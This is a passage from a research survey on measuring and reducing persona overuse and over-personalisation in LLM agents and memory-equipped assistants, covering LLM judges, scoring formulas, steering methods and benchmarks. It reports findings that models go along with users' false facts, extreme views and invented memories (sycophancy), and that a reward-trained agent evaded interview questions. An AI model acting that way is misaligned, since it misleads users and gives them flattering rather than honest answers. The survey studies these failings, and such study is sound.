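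However, these results don't show that the reward caused the evasiveness. Kim and colleagues didn't test the original Llama model. OpenCharacter, trained on synthetic role-play dialogues without this reward, was even less cooperative. Fine-tuning on simulated dialogue might be enough to make a model worse at answering interview questions. A better experiment would interrogate the same model before training, after next-token training and after PPO.

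Consistency scores can also favour repetition. One of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples is Anaís, a social work student who likes cooking. In almost every reply she talks about food connecting people or cultures, and she gets a perfect prompt-to-line score. Line-to-line consistency has the same weakness, because a repeated reply doesn't contradict the earlier one. A judge that flags facts not in the profile could also encourage persona overuse, because keeping to the profile is then the safest choice.

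Evidence that PPO itself made replies more repetitive is weaker. GPT-4o mini rated the trained patient at 35% for informativeness and 40% for adaptivity, compared with 72% for both in casual conversation. But the paper doesn't give these ratings for the untrained model, so the patient may have been equally uninformative before training. General instruction-following barely changed. Rewarding substantive answers as well, as PICON's formula does, would at least remove the incentive to evade questions.

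### How far to trust LLM judges

An LLM judge can catch contradictions that word overlap and sentence-pair classifiers miss, such as the one about the spouse, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model. Kim and colleagues compared 13 models with five annotators on 200 interview turns. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.885 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.83, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. The two Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning did worse than their counterparts without it.

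Reasoning helped in a different test, *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gave models a two-turn exchange and several profiles and asked which character was speaking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 68.8% right, compared with 90.8% for people. A judge that can't tell characters apart is unlikely to notice when an agent slips out of character. But the test probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers kept only cases that another language model had found difficult, and today's models are more capable.

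Judges do better on narrower questions. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the tone of a conversation had changed, and its agreement with the human majority reached a kappa of 0.89. Deciding whether two statements about a birth year conflict is similarly clear-cut, but deciding whether a reply suits an anxious patient is much more open to interpretation.

A judge can also repeat its verdicts without being right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.28 with human ratings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time and with other judges 76%, so the choice of judge can matter more than random variation in one judge's verdicts.

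Changing the judge can shift every score. When *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge of a personality task, average scores fell by about 0.7 with one alternative and 1.0 with another. The drop was similar for all the models, so comparisons between agents can still hold after a change of judge, even when scores from different judges are not comparable. A judge that does well on one kind of task may not do well on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that some moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks.

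The score also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. A harmless invented detail might get a 0 from Abdulhai and colleagues' judge, but with the five-point prompt in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* it might get a 3, the score for mixed or uncertain cases.

Judges' bias towards longer answers, an older concern, seems less serious now. *Reliability without Validity* found almost none in any of its 21 judges. But research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) shows that judges still tend to favour their own text and familiar text. This could have affected the consistency training, in which one Llama model rewarded another. The same paper describes evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human ratings better than one large judge.

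Using LLM judges also takes more money and time than counting words. Interrogating one persona with PICON's commercial models cost $0.54 to $1.59 and usually took 14 minutes to an hour. Open models reduced the cost to five cents or less, mainly for web searches, excluding hardware. Abdulhai and colleagues needed two to three days on two high-end graphics processors to generate and score 1,200 conversations, then about ten hours for PPO training, with two processors reserved for the judge.

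## Do the usual scores reward agents for overusing their persona?

An agent overuses its persona when it works persona facts into replies that do not call for them. In an example from Shin and colleagues, the partner asks about knitting, the agent's favourite hobby, and Llama 3.1 mentions its tattoos in the answer. When the researchers had the model reason step by step before replying, it brought up shopping instead, first in its reasoning and then in its reply.

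These extra facts are true of the persona, so a check for contradictions doesn't flag them. They also tend to raise C-Score and persona F1, which both reward mentions of the profile.

Researchers noticed a similar habit before large language models. *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) warned that models trained on the persona-heavy dialogues of Persona-Chat learn to show their persona in every reply. Its model estimated from the conversation how much the persona should matter, from 0 to 1, and weighted the persona accordingly when generating each reply. *WHAT, WHEN, and HOW to Ground* (2023) also treated whether to personalise a reply as a separate decision. A language model with the persona in its prompt has no separate step for this decision.

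### PANDA's Overuse score

Kim, Koo and Lim (2024), in *PANDA*, named the problem and proposed a score for it. They count a persona fact as overuse if the partner did not raise its topic, or if the agent gives too many facts on a topic the partner did raise. Both criteria come from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include being relevant and saying no more than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, the partner mentions going to a weekly book club, and Mistral 7B replies that it is a teacher who enjoys yoga every morning and drinking coffee.

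To calculate the score, GPT-4o first picks out the persona facts in the partner's message and in the reply. Each fact belongs to one or more of 14 topics, such as food, family or occupation. For each topic i, the program then calculates:

scoreᵢ = rᵢ / (ε + uᵢ) × log(wᵢ)

Here uᵢ is how often the topic comes up in the partner's message, rᵢ is how often it comes up in the reply, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The penalty wᵢ depends on the excess, x = rᵢ − uᵢ:

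- If the reply covers the topic no more than the message does, wᵢ = e, so log(wᵢ) = 1.
- If both cover the topic but the reply covers it more, wᵢ = (x + 1) × e.
- If only the reply covers the topic, wᵢ = e^(x + 1).

The program averages these scores over all the topics in either text and converts the average, A, to a number between 0 and 1:

Overuse = σ(log A) = A / (A + 1)

Suppose the partner mentions one hobby. If the agent replies with one fact about its own hobbies, A is 1 and Overuse is 0.50. With two hobby facts, A is 2 × log(2e), or about 3.39, and Overuse is 0.77. If the agent adds a fact about its family, the program divides by ε and Overuse is close to 1. In the paper's illustration, an off-topic reply scores 0.86, so the researchers' program may treat this case differently.

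A reply with no persona facts gets an overuse score of 0, the best possible, even if the partner has just asked about the agent's hobbies, while a fitting answer gets 0.50. The score therefore cannot detect an agent that ignores its persona.

All four models in the PANDA study had average overuse scores above 0.5 on Persona-Chat, from 0.612 for Gemma 7B to 0.773 for Mistral 7B. Gemma overused its persona least but also had the lowest persona F1, so a developer ranking the models by F1 would have put it last.

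Kim and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human annotators. After a majority vote over three rounds, the labels were an exact match 89% of the time. In one mistake, GPT-4o connected a remark about "short comings" with a persona fact about short hair. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people find replies with high Overuse scores less appropriate.

### Adding facts that do not fit

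Shin and colleagues tested whether models can choose among the facts in a persona. If they can, adding irrelevant facts to the prompt should hardly change their replies. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model and GPT-4.1 the same conversations with different parts of the persona:

- no persona
- only the facts that match the topic of the partner's last message
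- the matching facts plus one irrelevant fact
- the full persona

They also separated messages that touch on a persona topic from messages that do not. An unrelated message has no matching facts, so the models received no persona, one irrelevant fact or the full persona. In every condition, the scores compared the reply with the full persona. The table gives averages across the four models on Persona-Chat:

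| Partner's message | Persona in the prompt | Overuse | C-Score | Persona F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated | None | 0.598 | 0.112 | 0.052 |
| Unrelated | One irrelevant fact | 0.822 | 0.517 | 0.067 |
| Unrelated | Full | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.074 |
| Related | None | 0.666 | 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Related | Matching facts | 0.753 | 0.622 | 0.070 |
| Related | Matching facts and one irrelevant fact | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.073 |
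| Related | Full | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.075 |

Leaving the persona out was the right choice for unrelated messages, but those replies had the lowest C-Score and persona F1. With the full persona, C-Score rose about eightfold and persona F1 by about 40%. A single irrelevant fact raised C-Score by 0.405. Since each entailed sentence adds one point, the models probably used that fact in about two out of five replies.

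For related messages, the rise in C-Score from 0.070 to 0.622 is a real improvement, because the models now had the facts they needed. The further rise to 0.868 came from adding facts on other topics. A researcher who sees only the final score cannot tell how much of it comes from each kind of fact.

The pattern was the same when the models also received the partner's persona. It was weaker on MBTI-S2Conv, which has longer persona descriptions. For unrelated messages, Overuse rose from 0.344 to 0.616 and persona F1 from 0.084 to 0.096. For related messages, Overuse was already 0.858 without a persona and rose only to 0.890 with the full one.

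Comparing replies with what a person wrote did not reliably reward using the persona only when it was relevant. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, slightly favoured the appropriate level of persona use on Persona-Chat. For messages unrelated to the persona, it was 0.097 without a persona and 0.091 with the full one. On MBTI-S2Conv, it was highest without a persona even when the partner had raised a persona topic.

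Human ratings of persona consistency also often reward mentions of the persona. Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025), in *Score Before You Speak*, had raters give 3 points to a reply that reflects the persona and 2 to one that neither reflects nor contradicts it. *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering* gave these two kinds of reply 1 and 0. In *SimOAP* (2023), a reply unrelated to the persona got 0, the same as a contradiction. On all three scales, a sensible reply that leaves the persona out gets less than full marks. Agreement between C-Score and such ratings therefore doesn't show that C-Score measures appropriate use of the persona.

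Shin and colleagues suspect that models overuse personas because developers train them to satisfy every condition in a prompt, so they treat persona facts as instructions. The prompt used on Persona-Chat may have contributed, because it instructed the models to maintain their persona and allowed them to refer to its facts, but didn't instruct them to leave out facts that didn't fit. The models tested are also well behind today's best, so current agents might be better at choosing which facts to use, especially with clearer instructions.

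### Why was Overuse high without a persona?

Overuse averaged 0.598 for unrelated messages even when the model had not seen the persona, mainly because the prompt still contained the earlier conversation. People playing the personas had written that conversation, so the agent's earlier turns might already mention a dog or a job. Of 2,100 replies that Llama 3.1 wrote without a persona in its prompt, only 504 contained no persona information.

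Coincidence probably contributed too. If a model claims to love music without having seen the persona, and the persona happens to include a love of music, GPT-4o can label the remark as a persona fact.

The condition without a persona is therefore not a clean baseline. Some of those replies may also have been natural, because Overuse compares a reply only with the topic of the partner's last message. Suppose the agent mentioned its dog two turns ago and the partner now talks about the weather. If the agent replies that the rain spoiled the dog's walk, the score penalises the mention of the dog as off-topic. Neither paper reports Overuse for human-written replies, which would show how often people do this. The rise of 0.300 when the models received the full persona is better evidence of overuse than the absolute level.

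### The Persona Appropriateness Score

Shin and colleagues developed the Persona Appropriateness Score (PAS) to penalise both overuse and underuse of the persona. It compares the topics of the partner's message with those of the reply. The list of possible topics contains those of the personas, plus a dummy topic for a message or reply that touches on none of them.

The program turns the topics of each text into shares that add up to one. If U is the set of shares for the message and R the set for the reply, then:

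M = (U + R) / 2

PAS = 1 − √([KL(U‖M) + KL(R‖M)] / 2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which PostKS also uses to compare two sets of probabilities. The square root is called the Jensen–Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, this distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they share no topics, so PAS runs from 1 down to 0.

Suppose the message is entirely about hobbies and the reply is half about hobbies and half about pets. The shares for hobbies and pets are (1, 0) for the message, (0.5, 0.5) for the reply and (0.75, 0.25) for M. The calculation is:

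KL(U‖M) = log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.415

KL(R‖M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.208

PAS = 1 − √(0.623 / 2) = 0.44

A reply entirely about hobbies would have a PAS of 1, while one divided equally between hobbies, pets and family would score 0.32. A reply with no persona topic would score 0 in this example, but 1 if the partner's message had no persona topic either.

To score a whole system, the program averages PAS separately over related and unrelated messages and takes the harmonic mean:

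overall PAS = 2 × related × unrelated / (related + unrelated)

An agent that never used its persona would average 1 on unrelated messages and 0 on related ones, so its overall PAS would be 0.

In the researchers' tests on related messages, PAS was highest when the models received only the matching facts, and lower when they received no persona or the full one. This shows that PAS responds to both underuse and overuse, but the test favours it because the researchers chose the matching facts by topic and PAS also scores replies by topic.

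A reply can match the partner's topic and still be inappropriate. If the partner asks about knitting and the agent talks only about yoga, PAS is 1 because both count as hobbies. It is also 1 if the agent contradicts its persona by saying it hates knitting. But a good reply may score 0 if it changes the subject when there is nothing left to say about the old one. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that natural changes of topic are a problem for their score.

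### Do people agree with the scores?

The researchers compared the scores with human judgments twice. First, ten student volunteers each rated 50 different Persona-Chat replies from 1 to 5 for appropriate persona use, which gave one rating for each of 500 replies. Then workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 100 replies on a three-point scale, with three workers per reply. The table shows the correlation of each score with the human ratings:

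| Score | 500 replies, one rater each | 100 replies, three raters each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Persona F1 | −0.043 | 0.028 |
| C-Score | 0.026 | −0.054 |
| Persona distance | 0.010 | −0.235 |
| Overuse (lower is better) | −0.028 | −0.197 |
| PAS | 0.093 | 0.155 |

Persona F1 and C-Score had almost no relationship with the ratings in either study, so developers can't use them to judge whether a particular reply uses the persona well. Persona distance gives higher scores to replies whose keywords resemble the persona's. In the second study it had a statistically significant correlation of −0.235 with the ratings, which suggests that it may reward replies people consider worse.

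PAS had the highest correlation in the first study, but at 0.093 it was very weak and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. It was statistically significant only because the study had 500 replies. In the second study, the correlation of 0.155 was not significant.

Shin and colleagues stress that PAS was the only score with a positive correlation in both studies. But a higher Overuse score means a worse reply, so a useful Overuse score should have a negative correlation. By that standard, Overuse did slightly better than PAS in the second study, although 100 replies are too few to establish which is better.

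The human ratings were also too inconsistent to test a score well. In the second study, the raters' agreement was only 0.155 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure is roughly the correlation between two raters, even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the average of three raters. The correlation for PAS was still far below 0.6.

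The rating instructions in the first study may also have lowered its correlation. Raters had to give 5 points to a reply that used only appropriate facts, but 4 to one that correctly used none. PAS gives both a perfect score. So even a scale designed to measure appropriate use gave slightly more credit for mentioning the persona.

### Subtracting the tendency to overuse

Shin and colleagues also tried to reduce overuse by changing the model's internal activity as it replies. Their method, SCONPOS (Self-CONtrastive Persona Overuse Suppression), produces a steering vector in three steps:

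1. The model reads each conversation twice, once with the full persona and once with only the facts that match the partner's last message. It does not write a reply.
2. The system records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of each prompt in one layer of the network.
3. The system subtracts the second set of activations from the first and averages the differences over many conversations.

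The resulting vector, o, represents the average effect of the irrelevant facts. When the model writes a reply, the system subtracts a multiple of it from the activations, a, in the same layer:

a_new = a − λo

If one activation is 3.0, its average difference is 0.2 and λ is 5, the new value is 2.0. The researchers chose λ and the layer using separate validation data. The method requires access to a model's activations, so they tested it on the three models whose weights are public. A developer who can access a commercial model only through its ordinary interface could not use the method.

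The table compares ordinary prompting with the same prompt plus SCONPOS:

| Model | Persona-Chat: Overuse | Persona-Chat: PAS | MBTI-S2Conv: Overuse | MBTI-S2Conv: PAS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.917 → 0.743 | 0.049 → 0.301 | 0.861 → 0.722 | 0.322 → 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.880 → 0.718 | 0.138 → 0.345 | 0.827 → 0.746 | 0.354 → 0.455 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.777 → 0.496 | 0.285 → 0.486 | 0.728 → 0.656 | 0.480 → 0.528 |

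PAS was used to help choose the settings, which gives SCONPOS some advantage on that measure. A human comparison is better evidence. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of replies from each dataset and, by majority vote, judged the SCONPOS reply's persona use more appropriate in 76% of pairs on Persona-Chat and 68% on MBTI-S2Conv. They also found it more coherent in 68% and 60% of pairs, respectively. With only 50 pairs, the 60% result could easily be due to chance. In the knitting example, the model with SCONPOS answered the question and left out the tattoos.

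SCONPOS may work partly by making the model mention its persona less in general. It subtracts the same vector whatever the partner says, so the vector alone cannot make the model use the right fact. On related Persona-Chat messages, Overuse fell from 0.821 to 0.649, but PAS rose only from 0.422 to 0.441. If the method had removed only irrelevant facts, PAS should have risen more, so some replies probably lost relevant facts too. Steering three layers instead of one lowered Overuse further, from 0.652 to 0.591 across both kinds of message, but also lowered PAS from 0.377 to 0.352.

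The vector works less well on conversations of a different kind from those it was taken from. A vector from MBTI-S2Conv lowered Llama's Overuse on Persona-Chat to 0.811, while one from Persona-Chat itself lowered it to 0.743. This is consistent with what *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, that the effect of steering varies between concepts, prompts, datasets and layers.

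Steering can also have unintended effects on behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models, including Qwen2.5 7B, and used another model to score the models' replies for 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average. Much of this was a general shift between detailed and terse replies. They did not study persona overuse, but developers who use SCONPOS should check whether it also affects helpfulness or safety.

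The prompting methods in both studies had mixed results. Kim and colleagues found that asking Llama 3 to criticise and revise its reply lowered Overuse from 0.763 to 0.669, while the methods they tried on Mistral and Gemma slightly raised it. Shin and colleagues found that the same technique barely helped Llama 3.1, whose score on Persona-Chat went from 0.917 to 0.913. None of the published prompts told the model directly to leave out facts that didn't fit the conversation, which would be a simpler thing to try before changing a model's activations.

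Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, instead weight each persona fact by its importance in the current conversation. The model first writes a reply, G, using the full prompt, T. The system then calculates how much less likely that reply becomes when it removes fact i from the prompt:

importanceᵢ = log [p(G | T) / p(G | T without fact i)]

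It uses these weights to favour words that reflect the most important facts. This is meant to make agents follow their personas more closely, but it could make overuse worse. If the first reply to the question about knitting mentions tattoos, removing the tattoo fact makes that reply much less likely. If the probability fell from 0.02 to 0.001, the fact would have an importance of about 3.0. The system would then treat the tattoos as important because the model had already overused them.

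## When do assistants use what they know about the user where it does not belong?

Agents often bring up their own personas when nobody has asked, and assistants can do the same with what they know about the user. In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets its assistant, Gemini, draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history. In the announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) warned users about "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics, and asked them to give such replies a thumbs down.

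Gemini 3 can process a million tokens at once, but a user's emails and photos may exceed that many times over. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls choosing among them "context packing". If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on their next trip, Gemini searches recent emails for the booking and past restaurant reservations for the user's tastes. It can also use photos, earlier chats, and search and YouTube history. The system then puts the selected material into the model's input.

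Google calls it "tunnel vision" when Gemini relies too heavily on something it has inferred about the user. If a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia, Gemini may plan the whole itinerary around coffee shops. If a user with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, it may consider only running socks. After reading an email about the user's job as a software engineer, it may frame its answers around that job.

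The facts in these examples are correct, but other errors on Google's list start from a wrong inference. Gemini may suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who once bought tickets for their brother, or conclude from hundreds of photos that a parent loves golf when the parent only goes to watch their son. A more accurate profile would prevent the concert suggestions, but it would not prevent the coffee-shop tour, because the facts behind it were already correct.

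Users can correct Gemini, regenerate a reply without personalisation or use a temporary chat. But Venkatachary acknowledges that the model sometimes overlooks corrections, so a user who says they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

Google has since extended the feature to image creation (Washenko, 2026, *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation*) and to data from Google Wallet and Drive (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*). It has also added a summary in which users can see and amend what Gemini remembers (Davies, 2026, *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*). The summary should help users correct wrong facts more than it helps with tunnel vision. Google's January paper gave no figure for how often tunnel vision happens, and the company does not appear to have published one since,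 so it is unclear whether the problem has become less common.

### OP-Bench

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, measured over-personalisation with 1,700 questions from 20 simulated users. They took the users from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations that each continue over many sessions. One speaker in each conversation became the user and the other the assistant. A language model extracted the user's profile, and another wrote questions that might tempt an assistant to misuse it:

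- Irrelevance (418 questions). Most of these have nothing to do with the user's interests. For example, a keen cook asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. The other 100 are "baiting" questions that only seem related to the profile, such as when a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover.
- Repetition (882 questions). These are sets of different questions about one of the user's interests, such as how to stay productive, focus better and handle distractions when working from home.
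- Sycophancy (400 questions). The user invites the assistant to accept a false fact, an extreme moral view or an invented memory. One user asks whether the assistant remembers hearing about their studies in Germany, which they have never mentioned.

GPT-4o mini scores replies for irrelevance and sycophancy from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less over-personalisation. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.68 with human ratings. For repetition, a program converts each reply into a vector e and calculates how similar the replies are on average:

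S = 1 − average over all pairs [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

If three replies have pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.5 and S is 0.5. This score does not measure whether the replies mention the user's profile, so good answers to related questions also lose points for giving similar advice.

The researchers tested six language models without memory and with each of four memory systems. The simplest, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches the stored conversations for passages similar to the question. Mem0, MemU and MemOS first process the conversations into stored facts, preferences or other structured memories. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, multiplied by 100:

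| Memory system | Fully irrelevant | Baiting | Repetition | False facts | Moral views | False memories | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 26.8 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 23.4 | 41.9 |

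Adding memory lowered the six models' average scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The published averages do not all weight the three categories the same way. With equal weights, the drops range from about 32% to 54%. RAG lowered the scores least for every model.

These scores do not measure how often over-personalisation happens in ordinary use. The questions were all written to provoke it, and reviewers kept a question only if the reply written with memory was less appropriate than the one written without. They kept fewer than 40% of the 4,289 questions they reviewed.

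The prompt may also have contributed. It told the model to act as the user's friend and, where relevant, use their memories and personality to make the reply personal and engaging. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for budgeting strategies that anyone could adopt. The prompt lists dozens of stored preferences about adoption, painting and mental health, then tells the model not to violate any of them and to explain how its answer avoids doing so. To follow this instruction, the model would have to mention those preferences in its budgeting advice.

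A model without memory cannot misuse it, so its score of 83.1 is not a realistic target for an assistant that is supposed to remember its users. The scores need to be read alongside recall, which Hu and colleagues tested with LoCoMo's own questions about the conversations, using a language model to judge the answers. With GPT-4o mini, MemOS scored 77.9 out of 100, MemU 56.8, RAG 48.7 and Mem0 6.1. MemOS had the best recall but was nearly the worst at leaving out facts that did not belong. Mem0 did badly on both tests, though its recall was so low that there may have been a problem with the set-up.

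The false-memory questions also measure whether a model goes along with users who refer to conversations that never took place, which is a separate problem from misusing stored facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash often did so even without any memory, scoring only 26.4 on these questions.

### Why irrelevant memories get into replies

A memory system that always returns the closest matches will return something even for the cook's question about HTTP. Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved memories for completely unrelated questions, although most of these memories had little similarity to the question. The baiting questions are harder to handle because the memories retrieved for them are similar to the question, with an average similarity of around 80% for MemU. A system that discarded the weakest matches would still pass these memories on.

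*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. A search by similarity connects the preference to the request because both concern music, but following the preference would lead to the wrong recommendation.

Language models do not always ignore unsuitable memories. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gave more than twice as much attention to each token of memory as to each token of the question, and they suggest that this is why memories dominate the replies. Attention alone does not prove that a memory changed the answer, but Feng and colleagues have more direct evidence. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, stored preferences unrelated to cats made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, which pushed the reply towards party ideas.

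### Do more capable models make this worse?

Feng and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. In their benchmark, RPEval, a model must choose whether to ignore each stored preference, let it determine the whole answer, or use it for some suggestions alongside general ones. People checked the 953 pairs of questions and preferences in the test set. The researchers also combined several preferences with the same question.

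The table shows how often people and models were right when they should have ignored every preference:

| | One preference | Three to eight preferences: each judged correctly | Three to eight preferences: all judged correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 86% | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 45% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 57% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 52% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |

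GPT-5 did worst when there were several preferences, which fits the researchers' claim. But with one preference, Qwen2.5 7B, by far the smallest model, scored lowest. Four models from three developers are also too few to establish a trend, because the developers' training methods may differ in ways unrelated to capability.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models, which allows a better check. In 200 of their 500 test cases, the model's input includes memories from one part of the user's life and a question about another. A model fails if it misuses a memory in at least one of three replies. Another 100 cases require the model to use its memories, and the remaining 200 test sycophancy. The table shows failure rates for some of the models:

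| Model | Used irrelevant memories | Failed to use relevant memories |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 91.0% | 12.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 misused memories less often than the less capable Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro less often than Flash. The larger of two OpenAI GPT-OSS models did worse than the smaller one, while two sizes of Llama did about equally well. The pattern in RPEval therefore doesn't hold for language models in general.

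GPT-4o's low rate of misuse is less impressive because the model also failed to use relevant memories in more than half of the cases that required them. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both tests. Across all 18 models, the correlation between the two failure rates was only −0.38, so a model can use relevant memories well without misusing irrelevant ones.

The median rate of misuse, 53%, is probably much higher than users would experience, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures and kept the most effective ones. When they shuffled the memories among the test cases, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. A random irrelevant memory is therefore much less likely to cause a failure than one that resembles the question.

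### Instructions to use memories selectively

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only the memories that suit the request. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on formal messages that a model writes for a user. Each of ten invented users has about 152 stored attributes, including five preferences about how the assistant should write. The messages cover 39 situations, such as applying for a loan or resolving a tax discrepancy. A preference for bold text may be fine in a message to a tax official, but one for jokes is not. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

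The researchers calculated two rates. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied anyway, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that it applied. They then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to include preferences suited to the task and leave out the rest:

| Model | Misapplication: ordinary → selective prompt | Appropriate application: ordinary → selective prompt |
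|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% → 12.8% | 88.7% → 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% → 40.7% | 87.6% → 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% → 14.0% | 87.9% → 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% → 21.5% | 87.3% → 86.6% |

The prompt greatly reduced misapplication and lowered appropriate application by less than four percentage points. Yoon and colleagues argue that models apply all preferences more or less together instead of selecting among them. This may be true of Mistral 7B, which misapplied only 38.5% of unsuitable preferences but also applied only 49.8% of suitable ones. It does not fit the four models in the table, which applied suitable preferences about equally often with the ordinary prompt but had misapplication rates ranging from 41% to 86%. Gemini's improvement suggests that it could already distinguish most unsuitable preferences from suitable ones but did not act on the difference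 until prompted to.

These cases were unusually clear, because three of the researchers labelled each preference and they kept only those on which all three agreed. Other cases are harder to judge, such as how many coffee shops to include in a trip to Australia.

Step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary prompt raised the rates at which models applied both suitable and unsuitable preferences. With the selective prompt, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B misapplied fewer preferences and applied more suitable ones than the version without reasoning. Reasoning may help a model follow its instructions more thoroughly, in which case it would improve selection only if the instructions ask for it.

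Pulipaka and colleagues compared two more extreme instructions on five models. A permissive prompt told the model to actively use its memories to personalise every reply, while a restrictive one told it to ignore them unless strictly necessary. The restrictive prompt reduced the misuse of memories but also made models miss useful ones, and the permissive prompt did the reverse.

A third prompt had a better balance. The researchers produced it with GEPA, which uses a language model to read examples of failures and rewrite the prompt to prevent them. The new prompt instructed the model to distinguish directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and not to treat the user's opinions as facts. GEPA used 20 examples from each part of the benchmark, so the prompt might be less effective on other kinds of question.

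A general reminder to judge whether each memory applies can also backfire. Feng and colleagues collected cases in which a commercial assistant had used memories badly. With an ordinary prompt, the model handled every preference correctly in 48.2% of these cases. With the reminder, the figure fell to 12.6%.

Their own method, RP-Reasoner, reached 73.4%. It considers several things the user might want and ranks them in two ways: by how closely the user's question resembles what someone with that aim would have written, and by how likely the aim is given the stored preferences. It then adds the two ranks and chooses the lowest total. In the sleep example, the ranking might look like this:

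| What the user might want | Rank by wording | Rank by preferences | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calming audio only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Music with a strong rhythm only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A mixture | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The system recommends calming audio, because someone who wanted energetic music would probably not have asked for help sleeping.

On RPEval questions with several preferences, RP-Reasoner raised the share of individual preferences handled correctly from 40.0% to 52.2%, and the share of replies with no mistakes from 1.3% to 24.0%. It also slightly increased the number of replies that left out relevant preferences. The results from the commercial assistant include only cases where the assistant had gone wrong, so they don't measure how often such omissions would occur in real use, where RP-Reasoner might spoil some replies that were already good.

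### Removing memories before the model replies

A system can also filter out irrelevant memories before the model sees them. Pulipaka and colleagues first tried passing on only memories whose similarity to the question met a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% reduced the misuse of irrelevant memories from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the rate at which models failed to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%.

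Using a separate language model to select the memories had a much smaller downside. It reduced misuse from 50% to 31%, while failures to use relevant memories rose from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, possibly because a user's opinion on a topic is relevant to a question about it, even if it should not determine the answer.

Hu and colleagues tested five ways of processing memories after retrieval. Reminder tells the model to keep only the memories that help answer the question. Few-Shot-CoT does the same with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In Self-Critic, the model writes a reply, criticises how it used the memories and then rewrites it. ComoRAG and MARAG condense the memories into a short list of points. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o mini with MemU:

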